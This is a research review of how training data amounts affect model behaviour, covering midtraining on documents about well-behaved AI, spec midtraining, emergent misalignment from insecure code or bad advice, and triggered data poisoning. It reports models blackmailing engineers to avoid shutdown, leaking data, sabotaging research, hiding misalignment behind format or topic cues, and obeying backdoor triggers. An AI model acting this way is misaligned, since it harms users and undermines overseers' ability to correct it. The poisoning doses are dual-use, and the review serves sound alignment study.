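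Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did work in the same experiment, and models that learned to cheat also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. If they are right, it is harder to change a model with documents about well-behaved AI, because the web text used in pretraining already includes a great deal about AI that misbehaves.

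However, reinforcement learning doesn't always overcome the effect of documents. Several of the dataset's creators worked with Korbak on *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which used documents describing AI systems that may misbehave in a specially marked "quarantine" context but behave normally elsewhere. The researchers then rewarded a 120-billion-parameter model for giving dangerous advice, always in that context, and tested it outside. Without the documents, the model became misaligned almost everywhere. With documents covering three kinds of misbehaviour, misalignment outside the context stayed near its minimum in every run. Documents about only one kind slowed its spread but did not reliably prevent it.

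These models did not write out their reasoning, and the documents were meant to confine bad behaviour rather than instil good behaviour. A simpler method, asking for dangerous advice in the training prompt, generally worked about as well or better. Still, the experiment is evidence that the documents' variety can determine whether their effect survives reinforcement learning.

There is also some evidence that document training makes behaviour more durable under ordinary fine-tuning. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that later harmless fine-tuning could erase behaviour a 32-billion-parameter model had learned from alignment examples. The behaviour survived better if the model had first trained on documents.

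Developers can also use reinforcement learning to shape dispositions directly. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that training models on realistic scenarios that call for beneficial behaviour improved how they behaved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. One member of that OpenAI team had also worked on the midtraining experiment.

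### Whether the dose was too small

OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. How likely that is depends on whether the required amount is a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the pretraining data. If it is a fixed number, OpenAI used somewhat less than the 500 million tokens that worked in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If it is a fixed share, OpenAI may have used far too little. Assuming its model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, a figure similar to Qwen3's, the 0.09 percent share used in the smaller model would be about 27 billion tokens, or 80 times what OpenAI used.

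The results don't settle which of these is closer to the truth. The dose was large enough to affect answers to the multiple-choice questions. It may have been enough for familiar questions but too small for agent tasks. Or no amount of this material might have been enough for agent tasks, because it describes choices in stories and doesn't show an agent at work. Distinguishing these explanations would require training on several doses of the same documents and testing each dose on tasks ranging from close to their content to far from it.

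O'Brien and colleagues varied the amount of training text, but used their quarantine documents and fine-tuning on dangerous advice. They trained nine versions of the 120-billion-parameter model on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of documents. The smallest amount had little effect. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens, with a rate of 26 percent on questions like those in the fine-tuning data and 19 percent on more distant tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates were 38 and 26 percent. The researchers suspect that with more text the model learns the described misbehaviour better than the condition attached to it.

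That explanation may not apply to documents in which the AI behaves well, so higher doses might not have caused the same decline in OpenAI's experiment. In Baines and colleagues' tests, larger doses generally strengthened the intended motive, but the effect was weak. Neither study gives much reason to expect that a dose several times larger would have made OpenAI's result a strong success, though neither tested tens of billions of tokens.

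Model size did not have a consistent effect either. O'Brien and colleagues tried the settings they had chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model on 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family. The method did not work consistently at 30 billion. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment on tests far from the fine-tuning data, but not noticeably on questions similar to that data. The researchers had tuned the method only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so poorly chosen settings may explain the results at the other two sizes.

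The type of document may matter more than the amount. Anthropic substantially reduced misalignment in agent tests with only 41 million tokens of documents about a model's specification, followed by fine-tuning on examples.

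## Smaller targeted sets: specification documents and ethical advice

The experiment with 41 million tokens used a method called model spec midtraining. A spec is a document that sets rules for a model's behavior, like OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and it may also explain the reasons for those rules. Developers usually teach a spec by fine-tuning on conversations in which an assistant follows it, but the same good answers could follow from many different principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) propose explaining the principles to the model in ordinary documents before fine-tuning it on the conversations.

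### One set of examples, two sets of values

The researchers first demonstrated the method on a trivial subject, taste in cheese. They wrote two specs that endorse the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one spec explains them by a general preference for affordable things and the other by a general preference for American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must have come from the documents. Models trained only on the documents showed the values less strongly, so both stages contributed.

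Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, a test introduced in 2025. The model works as a company's email agent and reads in the emails that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation was a single exchange with a user, much simpler than the test.

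| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning only, with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The percentages are average misalignment rates. For Qwen2.5, the documents accounted for most of the reduction. For Qwen3, fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning already removed most of the misalignment, and the documents halved what was left.

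OpenAI had used eight times as many tokens and found no average effect on its agent tests. Its documents described choices made by AI systems in general, and its later training was unrelated to them. Li and colleagues' documents explained why a model should resist the specific temptation in the test, and the conversations that followed demonstrated the same principles. OpenAI also applied reinforcement learning after the documents, while Li and colleagues tested their models after fine-tuning. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

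### Trading documents for examples

Li and colleagues also measured how many fine-tuning examples the documents could replace. They kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every number of examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same performance, and Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer, or 10 times fewer if the examples included written reasoning.

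A 40-fold saving means that 2,000 examples have the same effect as 80,000. The saving in total text is much smaller, and there may be none. Assuming an average of 500 tokens per example, the 78,000 examples saved would contain 39 million tokens, about as many as the documents. The developer gains a mix of data that needs fewer demonstrations.

With the largest numbers of examples, Qwen3 did just as well without the documents if the examples included written reasoning, and both versions showed close to zero misalignment. Li and colleagues note that the documents may stop helping after a great deal of reasoning training, or that the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference. They trained only one model for each point on the curve. They also kept the amount of documents fixed, so the curve shows how the effect depends on the number of examples, but we can't learn from it whether 4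 million tokens of documents would have been enough.

Another experiment by the same group kept the number of training tokens constant and changed what the documents explained. The researchers wrote three specs around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the reasons. Both longer specs reduced misalignment more than the bare rules did. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with the subrules and 2 percent with the reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

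### Three million tokens of advice

Anthropic has used related methods on its own Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter version of the post, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4. The researchers concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the models acted as agents, they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

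The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in the tests. They generated scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and could reach it unethically, for example by sabotaging a rival AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which Claude behaved ethically. Training on these reduced the model's misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

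Next they changed how Claude wrote the responses by telling it in the prompt to show qualities such as honesty, openness about uncertainty and respect for human decisions. They removed these instructions before training. Claude still resisted the temptation in every transcript they kept, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. With the best set of instructions, the misalignment rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the difference did not come from the amount of data.

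The third dataset consisted of "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for help. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, says the decision belongs with the grid's own staff and leadership, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

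| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | about 3 million | about 1% |

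The last figure is inferred from two statements by Kutasov and colleagues. They say that the advice achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, which matches the 85-million-token set. They also say that the 19 percent rate for a poorer version of the advice was 19 times higher, which implies a rate of about 1 percent for the better version.

That poorer version left out the last step of writing the data, in which Claude reads each finished conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it better. Without this step the misalignment rate was 19 percent, barely better than 22 percent. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improves the user's question, raised the rate only to 2 percent, a change within the margin of error. A developer who had tried only the unrevised advice might reasonably have concluded that 3 million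 tokens was far too little data.

The advice data differs from the test mainly in format, so this result doesn't show that data far from the test works better than data close to it. The advice involves no tools and no threat to the AI, but each user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, which is the same moral choice as in the test. The researchers also aimed the data at the failure they were worried about, a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest, by giving Claude a summary of that failure at the start of the writing process.

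Also, most of the advice was probably not new to Claude Sonnet 4. The model wrote the responses itself, guided by extra instructions and the constitution, and then learned to respond that way without them. Training a model to use reasoning it can already produce on request may take much less data than teaching it new reasoning. If so, 3 million tokens may not be enough for a weaker model, or for a principle that the model can't already apply.

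Training on the advice generalised better than training on test-like scenarios. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misconduct on a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere when its training data resembles the test.

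These figures all come from Anthropic, which wrote the data, trained the models and ran the tests. The original tests are also no longer informative about its newest models. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, and Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test. However, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new failures and found recent Claude models taking unauthorised actions in simulated deployments.

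In the formula dose = c × D^β, better writing changes c. Revising the responses, or changing their subject, can evidently change c by a factor of ten or more. If the required dose is a constant share of the corpus, a corpus 28 times as large needs 28 times the dose, which is the same as the gap between the advice and the test-like scenarios. Comparing doses from two experiments therefore reveals almost nothing about β if the documents differed as well as the corpora. Neither Li and colleagues nor Anthropic varied the size of the pretraining corpus, so their results can't be used to estimate β either.

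### Documents about the constitution

Anthropic also trained models on much larger amounts of documents and stories. The researchers trained a base model on the documents, then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of conversations. The documents imitate web text such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, and most discuss the constitution or describe Claude acting in line with it.

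Kutasov and colleagues report that 14 million tokens of stories about a well-behaved AI significantly reduced misalignment, although none of the stories were about blackmail or similar temptations. A set of over 300 million tokens, mostly documents with some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. A large set with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65 to 19 percent. The rate kept falling as the researchers used more text, up to 350 million tokens, the most they tried, and they expect more text to reduce it further.

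This is the nearest thing to a dose-response curve in Anthropic's work, but the smaller sets were not random samples of the largest one, and their content differed slightly. The researchers expect this to have had little effect. Still, a single rewriting step mattered so much for the advice that repeating the comparison with random samples would be useful.

The documents left more misalignment than the advice despite using over a hundred times as many tokens (350 million versus 3 million), but the starting points were very different. Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on the advice after all of its normal safety training, when its average misalignment rate was only 22 percent. The documents went into a base model whose later training included hardly any safety data, and which was tested only on blackmail. A fair comparison of efficiency would need both kinds of data in the same model.

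The researchers also wrote about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI shows what they call good mental health. For instance, it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narration describes its thoughts as it does so. Adding these stories to the documents made misalignment 1.3 to 3 times lower than with the documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

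The rewritten novels that Tice and colleagues tried had a much smaller effect. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they follow the constitution closely and explain the character's reasons, or because Anthropic used a far more capable model.

The effect of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic prepared one version of a small Claude model without the documents and three with them, two of which also had better fine-tuning data. It then trained all four with reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour, and the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned. OpenAI had run a harder test, because its reinforcement learning included no safety training. Anthropic's result shows that documents can add to later safety training, but not whether their effect would survive a long period of training for other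 purposes.

### What worked examples are worth

Baines and colleagues, working outside the AI companies, produced clearer dose-response figures by varying the amount of training text about their trading charter at several model sizes. The table shows how often each model followed the charter when it conflicted with profit, after fine-tuning on cases where the two agreed. Figures in brackets are for control models trained on unrelated text instead of text about the charter.

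| Document tokens | 12 billion parameters | 27 billion | About 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% (21%) | – | – |
| 5 million | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | – |
| 19–20 million | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | 84% (53%) |
| 50 million | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | – |
| 190 million | – | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | – | – | 89% (no control) |

The token counts include repetition. Each model saw every document four times, so 50 million tokens means 12.5 million tokens of distinct text.

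One million tokens had no effect on the 12-billion-parameter model, while 50 million tripled its rate compared with the control. The 27-billion-parameter model scored about the same with 50 million tokens, so doubling the model's size did not noticeably change the amount of text needed. The largest model's score had already levelled off at 190 million tokens, and five times as much text did not raise it further. Its high score at 20 million tokens came from an earlier version of the training recipe and isn't strictly comparable with the others. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the controls vary a good deal, so small differences in the table mean little.

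About half of these documents apply the charter's rules to a specific case, choosing one crew from several. The rest only describe the charter and its purpose. When the researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens of descriptions alone, it followed the charter in 37 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for the same amount of the usual mixture. In the table, 5 million tokens of the mixture produced 39 percent. Measured against the controls, however, the descriptions did slightly better than that, so removing the worked cases had roughly the same effect as cutting the mixture to a seventh, or perhaps 7 million tokens.

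The subject matter probably explains part of why this seems to conflict with the finding that reasons matter more than demonstrations. The charter consists of arbitrary procedures, such as giving a run to the crew with more deferrals this quarter when two earlier criteria are tied. Good judgment would not lead a model to that rule, so the model has to learn how to apply it. Claude, by contrast, can already explain why blackmail is wrong. Anthropic's best datasets also presented the reasons together with a concrete situation and a good response to it. Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that principles and demonstrations work best together.

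Fine-tuning on some features of a character may not bring out the others described in the documents, although Anthropic had also hoped it would. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a version of Python with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and described all of them in the documents. Then they fine-tuned the models on code that used four of the rules. The models followed those four more often, but followed the other four less often than before the fine-tuning, at every model size.

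### Google's experience with Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported trying to apply Li and colleagues' method to a frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short document describing positive traits and generated two kinds of data from it. One kind was imitation web documents, such as forum threads and research papers, that describe Gemini as having the traits. The other was conversations in which the assistant shows these traits, mostly by giving advice on difficult situations.

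The team used four safety tests that differ from the training data in at least one important way. In the first, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm delusions. The second gives an agent strong performance incentives to break its constraints. The third is the agentic misalignment test. In the fourth, an AI auditor spends five turns trying to provoke a violation of a particular trait. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved the results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the conversations. General abilities stayed about the same.

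Models learned about the traits before their behaviour changed. The team asked open questions, such as which principles should guide a language model, and scored how well the answers matched the traits document. The first models trained on documents did better on these questions but didn't reliably show the traits in conversation. But Kutasov and colleagues found that models which knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. Both results can hold if knowledge is necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. Even at Anthropic, models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so they had not fully identified with the described character. The amount of training data that teaches a model the content of a spec may therefore be too small to change what it does.

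Google DeepMind's team spent many weeks of full-time work on the documents without positive results, and the training often badly damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model, before any chat training, seemed to help. So did planning each document in detail and having a model criticise and rewrite it. The team considers rewriting the most important stage to get right. This agrees with Anthropic's results, although DeepMind had modelled its process partly on Anthropic's. The team did not test most of these changes separately.

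The team mixed its synthetic conversations into the ordinary fine-tuning data in different fractions, but its write-up doesn't give the fractions. Mixing mattered because models that finished their ordinary training and then received only synthetic conversations were much more likely to behave strangely. The synthetic conversations also involved no tools, so the model sometimes became worse at using tools. That could make it seem better behaved in a test where the misconduct requires a tool.

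More generally, a model also learns whatever its training examples happen to have in common. To teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, the team wrote conversations with vague requests in which the assistant asked a question first. Each one was reasonable, but the trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the user wanted to know what 1 + 1 is. Every conversation called for a clarifying question, so the model had no examples of when not to ask one. More conversations of the same kind would only have strengthened the habit. The model needed ordinary requests with ordinary answers, which a count of synthetic tokens doesn't include.

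## Fine-tuning on harmful examples: the share that changes a model and the amount that restores it

Gemini's habit of asking for clarification went only slightly beyond its training examples. Harmful examples can have a much wider effect, known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a request for Python code with code that has a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

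They also ran two controls. In one, the assistant gave secure code in response to the same requests. In the other, it gave the insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model misbehave more broadly on the standard tests, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect.

Emergent misalignment is a change of disposition in the sense used here, because it appears without a trigger. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers have been able to vary the amount of harmful data. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining, but these did not prevent emergent misalignment.

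### How broad the change is

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test questions. Most studies use eight questions from the original work, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues picked these after seeing the results. The misalignment rate was 20 percent on the eight questions but 6 percent on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

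*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets produced more misalignment than insecure code did. To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Amplifying this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave and raised the probability it assigned to the bad advice in the training data. The researchers infer that a model can learn to give bad advice partly by becoming more like a bad character it learned in pretraining, and that it then takes on the character's other behaviour too.

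Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they could largely predict how evil the answers to a question would be from how close the question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Answers tended to be less evil as that distance increased (average rank correlation −0.73). The researchers found no general direction of misalignment shared by the different models. If they are right, the change is more like a behaviour that weakens as questions get further from the training examples than like a new character.

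How far misalignment spreads also depends on the kind of request. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, wrote 12 datasets that combine three subjects with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). Misalignment spread readily from one subject to another, such as from medicine to sport, but less readily from one task to another. The dose needed for broad misalignment therefore depends on the questions used to test for it.

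### Number of bad examples and share of bad examples

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how many examples it takes to produce the effect when all of them are bad. They used three of the advice datasets from Wang and colleagues, each with 5,900 examples, and worked mostly with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. After training on all the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples (295) had slightly more effect than training on the full set, while training on 1 percent (59) had little effect.

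Part of the difference between training on 59 and 295 examples comes from the number of parameter updates. With 16 examples per batch, 59 examples give about four updates and 295 give about 18. Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by how much they estimated each one contributed to the misaligned answers. When they repeated examples to match the number of updates in the full run, the most influential 1 percent produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1 percent produced almost none. The choice of examples also mattered at 5 percent, with one selection giving a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent and another only 20 percent.

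Wang and colleagues instead kept the total at 6,000 examples and replaced some of the bad ones with good ones from the same field. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the examples were bad health advice, but with insecure code it took 75 percent. The table shows these results beside those of Paulo and colleagues, with the number of bad examples calculated from the shares.

| Study and model | Bad examples | Share of the fine-tuning set | Misalignment on general questions |
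|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B, career advice | 59 | 100% | Little |
| Same | 295 | 100% | About as much as with 5,900 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o, health advice or code | 300 | 5% | None |
| Same, health advice | 1,500 | 25% | Mild |
| Same, code | 4,500 | 75% | Mild |

About 300 bad examples were enough to change one model broadly when it was fine-tuned on nothing else, but the same number mixed with 5,700 good ones had no visible effect on another model. The two studies used the same 44 test questions but differed in the model, the field of advice and the strictness of the grader, so the comparison is only suggestive.

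Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in different mixtures of correct and incorrect data. In finance, health and law, they saw noticeable misalignment only when more than 75 percent of the data was incorrect, and in coding they saw none in any mixture. Their evidence is weak because elsewhere they write that 10 to 25 percent incorrect data increases dangerous answers about tenfold.

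A much smaller amount of good data may be enough if it resembles the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. This almost eliminated the misalignment even when only 10 percent of the mixture was conversation. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, still saw mild misalignment when a quarter of their data was secure code. The difference is probably because the standard questions are also ordinary conversation, so the added examples directly show the model how to answer them.

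These results fit a constant share of harmful examples better than a constant number. By contrast, when Souly and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, the number of poisoned samples determined success even as ordinary data increased a hundredfold. When misalignment doesn't depend on a trigger, adding good examples weakens the effect of the bad ones. But a high share isn't sufficient, because the model also needs enough updates to learn from the examples. Training on 59 examples did little even when all of them were harmful.

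Wang and colleagues fixed the total size of their mixtures, so the number and the share of bad examples rose together. Separating their effects would require keeping, say, 1,500 bad examples of health advice while increasing the good ones from none to several hundred thousand. Without such a test, β can't be estimated. "Share" here means the share of the fine-tuning set. A few hundred short conversations are a negligible share of everything the model ever trained on, so if a constant-share rule holds, it must give much more weight to recent data than to pretraining.

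How thoroughly the model learns the bad examples may predict misalignment better than either measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally grows as the model's error on the bad data falls. They also varied the learning rate schedule, but no schedule produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and was clearly better aligned. Repetition, more examples and a higher learning rate can all reduce the error on the bad data, while good examples that contradict the bad ones would probably slow its fall.

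### Larger models shift more

To compare the effect across model sizes, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, each on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also trained a second copy of each model on secure code, to subtract any damage caused by fine-tuning itself. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

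The gap between the two copies grew with model size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap in both training runs. Three other open models showed a significant gap in only one run. The last column of the table gives the number of examples the model had been trained on at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, calculated from the batch size of 128.

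| Model | Parameters | Gap in alignment score, two runs | Examples before misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | About 1,000 in both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | About 3,100 and 1,500 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 | About 3,600 in the second run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) and 2.29 | About 4,600 in the second run |
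| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) and 1.00 | About 4,100 in the second run |

The largest chat model needed the fewest examples, which is consistent with larger models learning more from each one. But a large effect reaches statistical significance with fewer examples than a small one, so the last column partly reflects the effect size in the column before it. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is the same size as the chat version but needed more examples to change and changed less. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, which may explain this difference.

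By the last safe checkpoint, the models had on average learned 93 percent of what they would learn about writing insecure code, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. This result is compatible with the finding that misalignment follows the error on the bad data, because that error can keep falling after a model already writes insecure code reliably. But early stopping failed when the researchers replaced the code with reckless medical advice. All 12 models they tested became misaligned before learning 90 percent of the task. The correlation with model size was even stronger, at 0.90.

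Emergent misalignment also occurs in small models. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues studied it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and got 40 percent misaligned answers from a 14-billion-parameter model whose answers were still 99 percent coherent. All the models that Paulo and colleagues tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, became misaligned after training on bad advice. Schreiber and Goldstein's proposed threshold of 200 billion parameters therefore probably applies to training on insecure code, which has little in common with their test questions, and not to training on harmful advice.

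Other comparisons within that smaller range gave mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who trained two Qwen3 models on bad medical data and found misalignment rates of about 42 percent at 32 billion parameters and 0 to 9 percent at 8 billion. They also cite Dickson and colleagues, who found less misalignment in larger models between 1 and 32 billion parameters, though the trend was not statistically significant.

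On balance, larger models shift more at the same dose, as Bowen and colleagues also found for untriggered poison. How steeply the shift grows with model size is uncertain, because Schreiber and Goldstein set a different learning rate for each model, and their correlation for code depends heavily on a few very large models. They also measured mixture-of-experts models by total parameters. Qwen3-235B has only 22 billion active parameters, so ranking by active parameters would put it below Llama-3.1-70B.

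### A few hundred good examples

Wang and colleagues also reversed the change. They took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 updates, which they count as 120 examples, the misalignment rate had fallen to 0.1 percent, with a single ambiguous answer remaining. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5 percent. In Askin and colleagues' experiments with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, good examples from almost any of the 12 datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

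Comparing 120 good examples with 6,000 bad ones exaggerates how much easier it is to restore a model than to corrupt it, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset and nobody in this experiment looked for the smallest number that would corrupt the model. In the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, 295 bad examples were enough. Training on them took 18 parameter updates, fewer than the 35 that restored GPT-4o, though the two models and batch sizes differ.

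Some of the speed of recovery may be an artefact of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the restored model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the rapid recovery largely disappears with this correction, although they still describe a trend towards realignment. They tested only one model and mainly one dataset, so we can't tell how far the problem affects other studies, but answer length is easy to check.

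### What can remain after the tests look normal

A model can score well on the standard questions after corrective training and still differ from the original. Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of misconduct and found that every kind decreased during this training, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model restored with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one restored with secure code. The feature linked to dubious characters also remained more active than in the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the same field as the harmful ones undo the harmful training more fully, while examples from another field mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading.

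Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. To look for misalignment that this standard test missed, they asked the questions again with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data. The misalignment rate was 0.41 percent, about ten times as high as without the instruction, and nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in either format.

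Mixing good and bad data left a much higher rate of misaligned answers than 0.41 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, the same instruction produced misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time in GPT-4o and 31.2 percent in GPT-4.1. At 90 percent insecure code, the rates were 25.0 and 43.3 percent. In GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of insecure code hardly changed behaviour in the coding format. Its behaviour in ordinary conversation looked normal throughout, apparently because the good examples had taught the model not to misbehave there.

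The cue for misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Although nobody had designed a trigger, the mixture had produced something close to a backdoor with a broad trigger.

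Good data therefore seems to work better after the bad data than alongside it. With four good examples for every bad one, the mixture with 20 percent insecure code still produced a rate of 22.3 percent in the coding format. Training on 10,000 good examples after the 6,000 bad ones, or fewer than two good examples per bad one, reduced the rate to 0.41 percent. These results come from fine-tuning alone, and none of these studies measured how the number of good examples needed to restore a model changes with its size.

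## Why a trigger may depend on the count and a disposition on the share

There is fairly strong evidence that a triggered behaviour needs a constant count of documents, but the evidence that a disposition needs a constant share is indirect. The table lists the experiments relevant to this difference. A dagger marks studies that gave models of different sizes the same dose, and a dagger in brackets marks those where the doses matched only roughly.

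| Study | Behaviour | Model sizes (parameters) | Dose and share | What varied | Effect | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues † | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.6–13 billion | 420,000 tokens (0.0035–0.00016%) | Size, corpus, dose | Worked at every size | Post-training not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues † | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.6–7 billion | 1 million tokens (0.001%) | Size, dose | Clear at every size | Survived post-training |
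| Hu and colleagues † | Harmful command after a trigger | 0.6–4 billion | 100 million tokens (0.1%) | Size | 3–30% of prompts | 13–93%, rising with size |
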